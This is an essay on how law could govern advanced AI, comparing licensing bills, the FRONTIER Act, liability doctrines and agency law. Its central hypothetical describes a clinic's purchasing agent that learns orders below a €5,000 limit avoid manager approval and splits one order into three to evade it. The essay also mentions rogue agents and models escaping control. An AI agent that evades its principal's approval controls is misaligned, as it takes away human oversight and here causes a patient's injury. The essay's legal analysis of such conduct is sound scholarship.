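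In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further and propose that high-risk AI should be "unlawful by default" until its developer shows that it is accurate and fair, does not discriminate or manipulate people, and has a legitimate purpose. Their main concern is the burden of proof. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool usually lacks the evidence to prove the bias, whereas the developer has the data and can run the tests. Their proposal would forbid the use of a system when nobody knows whether it is fair, which present law generally allows.

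This argument is strong when applied to a system with a defined task, such as ranking CVs or setting credit limits. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer cannot show that every use will be fair.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. The FDA regulates a drug's testing as well as the finished product. A company needs the agency's permission before testing a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trials. The company tests a fixed substance for a stated condition, and officials decide whether to approve it based on the evidence from those trials.

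They find that the most advanced AI fits the method badly in several ways. A drug has a fixed formula, but for AI it is unclear whether the regulated product should be the model, a particular version of it, or the system that another company builds on it. Drug trials measure known kinds of harm, while experts disagree about what harms AI could cause and cannot reliably estimate their probabilities. Harm from AI can also spread from one system or user to others, and several companies may share the work of building and running a system.

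Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose a regulator gives an agent 3,000 test tasks and sees no dangerous failures. If the agent's true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is lower. But if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, it could still fail dangerously almost 1,000 times a day. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, which is why the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval, but new drugs reach patients more gradually.

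Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend learning from other forms of regulation and improving the tests first. This is sensible if serious harm is likely to begin with small incidents that regulators can learn from, but less reassuring if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions reach a similar view in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that a licensing authority would need staff whom governments struggle to hire, and measurable standards for qualities such as fairness, which nobody has agreed on. One regulator for all AI would also overlap with agencies that already supervise medicine, banking and transport. They prefer to start with reports of harmful incidents and government-supervised outside audits, which would teach officials about the risks without requiring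 them to judge every model.

They also warn that licensing could protect established companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million. That is 0.1% of the annual revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 10% of the money available to a start-up that has raised $200 million. The established company may therefore welcome the licence. This could explain why Altman supported licensing at the hearing and why Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported the senators' framework, but a simpler explanation is that they thought the technology was dangerous.

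The risk to competition depends on which models need a licence. Only very well-funded companies can train the most advanced models, so a licence limited to those would keep few rivals out. The 2023 framework also covered models for uses such as facial recognition. Small companies build such models too, so the concern about competition is more serious there.

### What replaced the licence

The main proposals of the next three years moved away from permission in advance:

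| Proposal | What it regulates | Permission needed first? | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Firms that develop powerful general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Yes | Refuse or withdraw the firm's licence |
| S. 2938, September 2025 | The release of the most advanced models | No, but the developer must take part in government testing | Bar release by a developer that doesn't take part |
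| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Firms that develop, release or internally use the most advanced models | No, but large developers must register | Emergency order from the commerce secretary |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | The care that firms take, and the release of the most advanced models | Apparently not | Block the release, which the firm could challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Firms' safety practices, and the release or use of a model | No | Court order at the Commerce Department's request |

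Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the US Senate on the same day that Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a programme offering standardised and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials on request, which could include code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2938 (119th) Bill Overview*. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a figure also given in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

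The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the tests went badly, unless Congress later gave the department more power. The department would have to recommend a system of federal oversight to Congress. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the compulsory disclosures and fines already amount to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into active regulation. They do already amount to regulation. Their growth into active regulation is only a prediction, but officials who had just seen a model fail a safety test would have a strong case for asking Congress for the power to block its release.

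Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, citing the attacks by rogue agents. The bill had been in the Commerce Committee for almost a year. Blackburn's draft of March 2026 includes a similar testing programme, and MeriTalk reports that certain developers would have to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department.

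### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow:

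- **Every developer of a frontier model**, meaning a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety plan, pay for an outside audit every year and register.
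- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures are adequate.

Registration resembles a licence in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without it, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete filing. The developer only has to pay a fee and file its name, offices, owners and contacts. The bill's licences are for verification organisations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. They can lose the licence if models they verified turn out to be too dangerous.

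Verifiers would have to make value judgements as well as technical ones. Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A verifier might have to decide whether a likely medical breakthrough justified a small chance of a deadly cyberattack.

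The commerce secretary could intervene if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier discovers that a model is helping users to design a biological weapon:

1. The verifier must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The developer must first have a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
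3. The provisional order generally lasts no more than 45 days, during which the developer can ask for a hearing.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to ten years in prison. The order would also cover altered copies of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by training the model a little more.

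This procedure treats AI as an activity more fully than the EU's product rules do, because it covers internal use and its duties continue whether or not the company sells anything. Like Britain's law on automated vehicles, the bill also applies rules written for people to what software does. The catastrophic risks it covers include conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if such conduct is committed by an individual".

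The bill counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. The secretary would have had a harder time justifying an emergency order, because that requires finding a present or impending risk of far greater damage.

The bill's thresholds are also flawed. Officials must review them every two years and consider how much more efficient training has become, but they may only raise the thresholds. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring it under the law.

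The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925*. This bill and S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's alternative

Senate negotiators worked on a separate bill in September. It would make companies responsible for designing "safe AI products", according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). That is the language of product law, but the draft would enforce this responsibility by supervising the firm. Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its models. The government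 could also block the release of some models.

Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step, and the negotiators had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump had already suggested that existing powers were enough, so he might not sign a bill that passed.

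On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Outside evaluators would examine developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the casualty and damage thresholds are the same as in the FRONTIER Act.

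*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out critics' two main complaints. The evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This is a serious problem because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and the draft would never let the department set standards for evaluators.

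The other complaint was about the court's role. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the bioweapon model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to prepare a detailed case while the model stayed in use. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

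An official could use a safety order to punish a company for political reasons, so it is reasonable to want a judge involved early. But a judge could review a short provisional order within days, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model in use while the case is argued.

Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. Part of that criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act too, because its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models for that reason. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER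 Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

Some lawmakers still want to require permission in advance. Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had called for a new federal agency and certification of new models, and that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to pause AI development.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

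A legislature or court can also regulate an activity by letting anyone do it and making them pay for any harm they cause. American courts already do this for a few activities, such as blasting. If a demolition company takes every precaution and its explosion still cracks a neighbour's wall, the company must pay for the damage.

Under the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The victim of such an activity has to prove that it caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

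Weil, the law professor who warned senators about rogue agents, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI should qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. He reasons that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so a serious risk remains even if the developer is careful. He also thinks negligence law is too narrow. A jury can decide whether a developer skipped a particular test, but it will rarely decide that the developer should have spent two more years on safety research or not trained the model at all. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for all the harm, so it has a reason to consider those choices itself.

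The condition about common usage is an obstacle, because millions of people use AI every day. Weil's supporters can answer that very few companies train the most advanced models. But under the institute's commentary, supplying gas and electricity is common usage even though few companies do it, because the service is familiar and reaches most of the community. A court could apply the same reasoning to a popular chatbot, but less easily to an experimental model that only its developer has used.

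*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990) suggests another objection. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the clean-up cost the railway about $981,000. The railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, arguing that such shipments were abnormally dangerous. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that negligence law was adequate because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. A judge might likewise decide that better containment would have stopped an agent from leaving its test environment. Weil's argument is more convincing when no known precaution would have prevented the harm an agent caused.

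Even where the rule applied, it would cover only physical harm, so a company that lost data or business to a rogue agent would usually need another claim. Making a developer pay for all the harm its model causes could also discourage worthwhile projects, because the developer receives only part of the benefit that society gets from a useful model. Lawmakers could subsidise useful research instead of leaving victims to bear the losses.

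Liability alone also cannot deter a developer from risking more harm than it could pay for. Weil proposes increasing the damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion more harm than its developer could pay for. The expected cost of that excess harm is $10 million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer face the full expected cost, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also has an expected cost of $10 million.

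If the smaller accident caused $10 million of damage, the extra award would be 100 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. To calculate the award, a court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 1,000.

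Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would then have a reason to examine a model before anyone was hurt. If no insurer would cover it, the developer could not lawfully go ahead, so compulsory insurance could work like a licence, with private insurers deciding who gets one.

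## The same autonomous agent under each framing

Suppose a chain of clinics in Europe buys an AI agent from a software company. The chain gives the agent access to email and payments and tells it to keep supplies in stock and cut costs. A manager must approve any order above €5,000. The agent may store notes on what works.

By the second month, the agent has written in its notes that orders below €5,000 arrive four days sooner because they don't need a manager's approval. In the fourth month the clinics need €12,000 worth of examination gloves. The agent finds a cheaper supplier and places three orders of €4,000 each. Unlike the old gloves, the new ones contain latex, as the label on each box states. A nurse who has used latex-free gloves at the clinic for years doesn't read the label. A patient whose records mention a latex allergy has a severe reaction, and the medical bills and lost earnings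 come to €200,000.

The gloves are not defective, so the patient has no good claim against their manufacturer. Nobody told the agent to split the order or to buy latex. No country applies all six framings to an agent like this, so the table uses the closest existing law, or a plausible one where none exists. "Drift" means the gradual change in the agent's behaviour.

| Framing | What someone checks beforehand | Who must notice the drift | Who pays the €200,000 | What the patient must prove | What someone can withdraw |
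|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Probably nothing, because buying supplies is not on the AI Act's high-risk list | Nobody, unless the agent counts as high-risk; then the software company and the chain | Nobody, under these rules | Nothing, because the rules offer no compensation | The agent, from every customer, if it breaks the rules |
| Product liability | Nothing | Nobody, but the software company may pay for missing it | The software company | A defect, the injury and the link between them | Nothing |
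| Activity licensing | The chain's spending controls, records and staff | The chain, for as long as it runs the agent | The chain, or its insurer if the licence requires cover | Usually carelessness by the chain | The chain's permission to run such agents |
| Professional liability | The nurse's qualifications | Perhaps the engineers, if a court treats them as professionals | The nurse's employer or the engineers' employer | Care below the professional standard, which caused the injury | The nurse's registration |
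| Agency | Whatever the chain chooses to check | The chain | The chain | A wrong by the agent, or carelessness in choosing or supervising it | The agent's authority to act for the chain |
| Licensed agent | The agent's performance in a purchasing test | The firm named on the licence, and the authority when it re-examines the agent | The named firm or its insurer | Buying below the standard of a careful purchasing officer | The agent's licence, at every clinic that uses it |

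### Checks before the agent starts work

European law requires the manufacturer to assess the gloves, which are medical devices, but it probably doesn't require any assessment of the agent that chose them, because the agent doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

Even a demanding licensing exam might have missed the problem, because on its first day the agent had no notes and no record of how long approvals took. An examiner would have had to run the agent for months or fill its memory with realistic notes before the test. An assessment by the software company would have the same weakness. Human purchasing officers don't need a licence, so a licensing authority would also have no existing exam to adapt.

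An inspector who looked at the clinic chain instead of the software could have found the flaw on the first day. The limit applied to each order separately, and nobody added up orders to the same supplier. This is an advantage of licensing the activity, but inspecting every business would be expensive. If 100,000 businesses wanted to run agents that can spend money, and each inspection took two days, the authority would need about 900 inspectors working for a year. A legislature could instead impose a duty to control spending and require inspections of only a sample of businesses.

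### Noticing four months of drift

A purchasing manager could have read the agent's notes in a few minutes. Three orders to a new supplier on one day would also have stood out in a weekly summary. The software company was less able to notice the orders, because it may have thousands of customers and no right to read their business records.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations decide in advance who is accountable, rather than rely on finding "a single decisive actor" afterwards. It also recommends recording each agent's actions and giving every copy its own identifier. A licence could make these precautions compulsory. Product liability gives the software company a reason to prevent drift but gives the chain little reason to open the notes.

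The chain could not easily argue that nobody expected an agent to behave like this. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. They add that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that developers should not escape a negligence claim just because the route to an injury was new or obscure. A clinic can foresee that an unsupervised change of medical supplies might hurt a patient, even if few people could have predicted that a note about delivery times would lead to an allergic reaction.

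### What the patient would have to prove

The patient's simplest claim is over the nurse's mistake and has little to do with AI. A competent nurse checks for latex before treating someone with a known allergy, so the chain would probably be liable. Professional liability works here only because a nurse stood between the agent and the patient. If the agent had sent the gloves directly to a patient who changes dressings at home, there would be no nurse's conduct to judge.

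A product liability claim against the software company could focus on the approval limit. The patient would argue that people are entitled to expect an agent not to evade its customer's controls. The company could reply that every order was below the limit. The patient has the better argument, since the purpose of the limit was obvious and software can easily add up related orders.

The link to the injury is harder to prove. If the manager approves 50 orders a day without reading them, the manager would have approved the latex gloves too, so the evasion made no difference. The European directive helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but what the manager would have done is not a technical question. The patient might do better to argue that the agent was defective because it didn't check whether the new gloves matched the old ones.

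Under agency law, a human buyer who split the order would have disobeyed the chain but would still have been working for its benefit. The chain would therefore normally be liable for the buyer's carelessness. But software has no legal duty to be careful, so the patient would have to show that the chain itself was careless in choosing or supervising the software.

The chain would probably have to pay for the gloves as well. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains that a customer may ratify an unauthorised purchase by accepting it afterwards. The chain arguably did so by paying the invoices and using the gloves. The article also suggests that the software provider could be the customer's legal agent, which would give the chain a claim against the provider.

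### Goals, learning and autonomy compared

| Framing | Pursues goals | Learns after release | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Poorly: an assessment covers a stated purpose, and "cut costs" leaves the means open | Partly: the maker can plan for notes but cannot know what they will contain | Partly: the maker can design controls, but the customer decides what the agent can access |
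| Product liability | Partly: a court can judge the agent's chosen means, but the victim must show a defect | Well in Europe: the maker answers for changes while it controls the product | Well: the claim does not depend on anyone having approved the act |
| Activity licensing | Partly: conditions can forbid some means, such as changing suppliers, if officials think of them | Well: the operator's duties continue while the agent changes | Well: the operator answers for how it runs the agent, not for each approval |
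| Professional liability | Partly: experts can say whether engineers should have expected shortcuts, but customs are unsettled | Partly: engineers may have a duty to keep checking, if that is the custom | Poorly: the standard judges a professional's decision, and here no professional made it |
| Agency | Well: people have always given agents incomplete instructions, and the law has rules for interpreting them | Partly: a principal must supervise, but software can change without visible signs | Partly: principals answer for acts they never approved, but usually only if the agent committed a wrong |
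| Licensed agent | Partly: an exam can tempt the agent to take shortcuts, but cannot include every shortcut | Poorly: the licence covers the agent as examined, and each clinic's copy stores different notes | Well: the licence exists to let the agent act alone |

Several scholars have started from agency law because it has rules for incomplete instructions, although most of them don't think it can apply to software unchanged.

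### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on intent. If software has no intentions, a company might escape those rules by replacing employees with software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two remedies. Courts could treat a program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the companies that design and use it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In both cases, people and companies would be responsible, not the program.

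The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin base this on why the law considers intention at all. In American defamation law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. A program cannot be frightened, so they see no reason to give it the same protection. But its developer might block useful answers for fear of lawsuits. They prefer a negligence standard in defamation cases, which reduces that risk because a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable.

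In the clinic case, the chain would owe the same care as if it had employed a human buyer. A reasonable buyer for a clinic would have checked for latex, so the patient could win without explaining how the agent worked. The software company would face the test for defective design, which compares a design's risks with its usefulness. It would probably lose too, because adding up related orders takes little effort. The approach helps less with dividing the €200,000 between the two companies, since Ayres and Balkin say only that each company's duty depends on its role.

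Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that attributing intentions to software encourages people to see it as human. They fear this could lead to legal personhood for software and shields against liability. The objection is a little unfair to Ayres and Balkin, who, as Desai and Riedl acknowledge, insist that humans are responsible.

Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. An agent acts on other systems through interfaces, which can block unauthorized requests. A weekly spending limit for each supplier would have stopped the three orders. But the clinics' payment system already enforced the limit someone had set, which was badly designed. A spending limit also would not have detected latex.

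### The limits of agency law

The law professor Noam Kolt also uses agency law mainly to identify problems. An instruction to keep supplies stocked and cut costs leaves most decisions open. Kolt (2026) explains that a human agent must interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal wants. A reasonable buyer would have understood that managers wanted to see large purchases. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. Such an agent might have asked whether latex mattered, but every question takes some of the time the chain bought the agent to save.

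Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual methods of controlling human agents work less well on software. Employers offer bonuses and threaten dismissal, but the purchasing agent had nothing of its own to gain or lose. Giving it a financial interest would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A second AI system could monitor an agent that works too fast for people to follow, but the monitoring system may have similar faults.

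Applying agency law mechanically could reward poor supervision, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't control. The chain might argue that it couldn't control an agent that evaded its limit. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The software company could have changed the design for every customer, and the chain could have compared the gloves, so both should be liable. The ability to pay is a weaker reason for liability, because relying on it could move most of the cost to the richer company even if the other had been more careless.

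Kolt identifies another difficulty in the standard of care. Agency law requires more care from specialists, so an agent sold for hospital purchasing would have to meet a higher standard than a general office agent doing the same job. Large developers might then avoid making specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents may be less safe.

The chain may not be the agent's only principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers' influence over agents, and would adapt the law to provide them. According to the University of San Diego's *LRC AI Speaker Series* (2026), that influence is persistent and extensive but partly hidden. If the purchasing agent took shortcuts because of its training, the chain's instructions explain only part of what it did. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes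 that most of these proposals rely on the common law of countries such as the United States and leave out civil law. European courts would therefore have to adapt them further.

### Agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, and requiring companies to design agents that refuse to break the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever it benefits their users and the risk seems acceptable. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the separation of legal duties from legal personhood the proposal's central innovation.

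O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a tool could have legal duties, using the example of a knife. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so. They also argue that software can break laws that depend on intention, because an intention may be largely a plan to achieve something, which does not require consciousness. If that remains disputed, lawmakers can choose whichever approach best protects people.

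*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and concludes that doing so achieves the practical aims of personhood without granting it. In the clinic case, a note about the limit followed by three orders just below it looks very much like a plan. But the patient would not need to prove a plan, because carelessness is enough.

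A law-following agent might still have bought the gloves, because buying latex gloves is legal and the approval limit was a company rule, not a law. O'Keefe and colleagues do want agents to follow basic tort law, which includes a duty of reasonable care. An agent with that duty should have considered which patients the gloves would touch. This is harder to build and test than a refusal to hack a server, because the agent must notice the danger before it can tell that the duty applies. O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case for agents used by governments, where legal immunity often prevents lawsuits. They are unsure when the law should require law-following agents elsewhere.

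The proposal would be more useful after the injury. If the agent had owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, the chain could be liable for the breach, as an employer is for an employee's. This would fill the gap in agency law that LawAI identified. A legislature could achieve the same result more simply by making the chain liable for conduct that would be careless in a person, much as Britain does for traffic infractions by automated vehicles.

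### Identifiers, registers and insurance

Another group of proposals would link each agent to someone who can answer for it. Hadfield (2026) supports registering and identifying autonomous agents. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, describes a register with three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined information about the agent and gives it legal protections, which encourage companies to join.
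- Full registration requires a contract for resolving disputes and a surety bond, a guarantee that can pay claims up to a fixed amount.

Blycha and colleagues propose their own register, in which software would also check each action against the agent's contracts and the applicable law. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a different approach to privacy in the Chinese government's identity system, whose design keeps identities from the businesses involved and reserves disclosure for a legally authorised authority.

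CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* calls identification the fundamental problem, summed up as "Which AI did it?" That question suits an attack by unknown agents, but the clinics already know which agent bought the gloves. An identifier would help them mainly if the new supplier used it to look up the agent's authority. AI Frontiers suggests that companies could register this information for others to check before a large payment.

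A profile would have revealed the problem only if it listed the approved suppliers and not just the €5,000 limit. Suppliers would also not have to check it, and a new supplier has little reason to look for grounds to refuse an order.

A bond would compensate the patient only up to its value, whereas insurance could cover the whole loss. If one purchasing agent in 10,000 caused a €200,000 injury each year, claims would average €20 per agent a year, before the insurer's expenses. But many agents can share a fault. If 5,000 clinics ran the same agent and an update caused a similar injury at 1% of them, the insurer would face €10 million in claims at once.

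Werbach expects registration to produce the information that insurers need. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Their warning is a good argument for making insurance available, but it does not show that insurers need a system as elaborate as theirs.

Some proposals would go further and create a legal entity for agents. Delaware has proposed testing one under regulatory supervision, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Nay runs an AI company and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

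In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but each acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question and replace. The patient can already find two companies to sue, and a separate entity for the agent would have the same funding problem as the European Parliament's electronic persons.

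### The case for keeping AI a product

The strongest argument for product liability is that the patient needs to identify only who made the agent and what was unsafe about it. The court doesn't need to decide what the agent intended, whether it had authority or whether its engineers belong to a profession. The maker is often a company that can pay damages, and it can fix the fault for every customer. It also cannot reduce its liability by making the agent more autonomous, which is the danger Kolt sees in agency law. Ayres and Balkin themselves rely on product law for a language model that defames someone, comparing it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist.

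Lawmakers did not write the European directive specifically for autonomous agents, but it gives this patient a claim. *AI Identity* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for such agents.

But the maker may not be able to pay. A start-up with few assets might have built the agent on a large company's model. The patient could sue the large company as the maker of a component, but would have to show that the model itself was defective. This could be difficult because, as *AI Agents are not ready* explains, the companies that train, host and adapt a model all shape an agent's behaviour, as do its users.

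Product liability also helps little when a company causes harm while testing a model it has not released. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety.

Product liability also gives the chain little reason to improve. The chain gave the agent access to payments, set a weak limit and never read the notes, but it can carry on as before if the software company pays the whole €200,000.

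### Combining the framings

Combining product liability with duties on the chain would deal with this. The European directive does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim when someone else was also careless. The patient could therefore collect the full €200,000 from the software company, which could then claim a share from the chain. If a court put the chain's share at 40%, the chain would repay €80,000 and so have a good reason to read the agent's notes. The patient would not have to wait while the two companies argued over their shares. Britain has a similar rule for automated vehicles, under which insurers must pay victims before recovering the money from others.

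Contracts between the companies could change this division. Suppose the software company's terms cap its liability to the chain at one year's fees, which is €6,000. If the patient sued the chain instead and the cap applied, the chain would bear the other €194,000. Lawmakers who want both companies to take care would have to restrict such terms.

Adding more framings could duplicate work. With a product assessment, an operating licence, a register and compulsory insurance, four organisations might demand records of the same four months, and each might assume that another had read the notes. A legislature could reduce both problems by dividing the work. The software company could test whether its agents evade limits, the chain could review the notes and approve new suppliers, and the authority could receive reports only of serious incidents.

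Even several framings together can leave a loss largely uncompensated. Suppose the new supplier is fraudulent, collects 50 payments of €4,000 and delivers nothing. The agent has evaded the same limit and the loss is again €200,000, but nobody is injured. The European directive does not compensate businesses, the AI Act probably required no assessment, and no professional was involved. If the supplier has disappeared, the chain can sue only the software company, under a contract that may limit its claim to €6,000.
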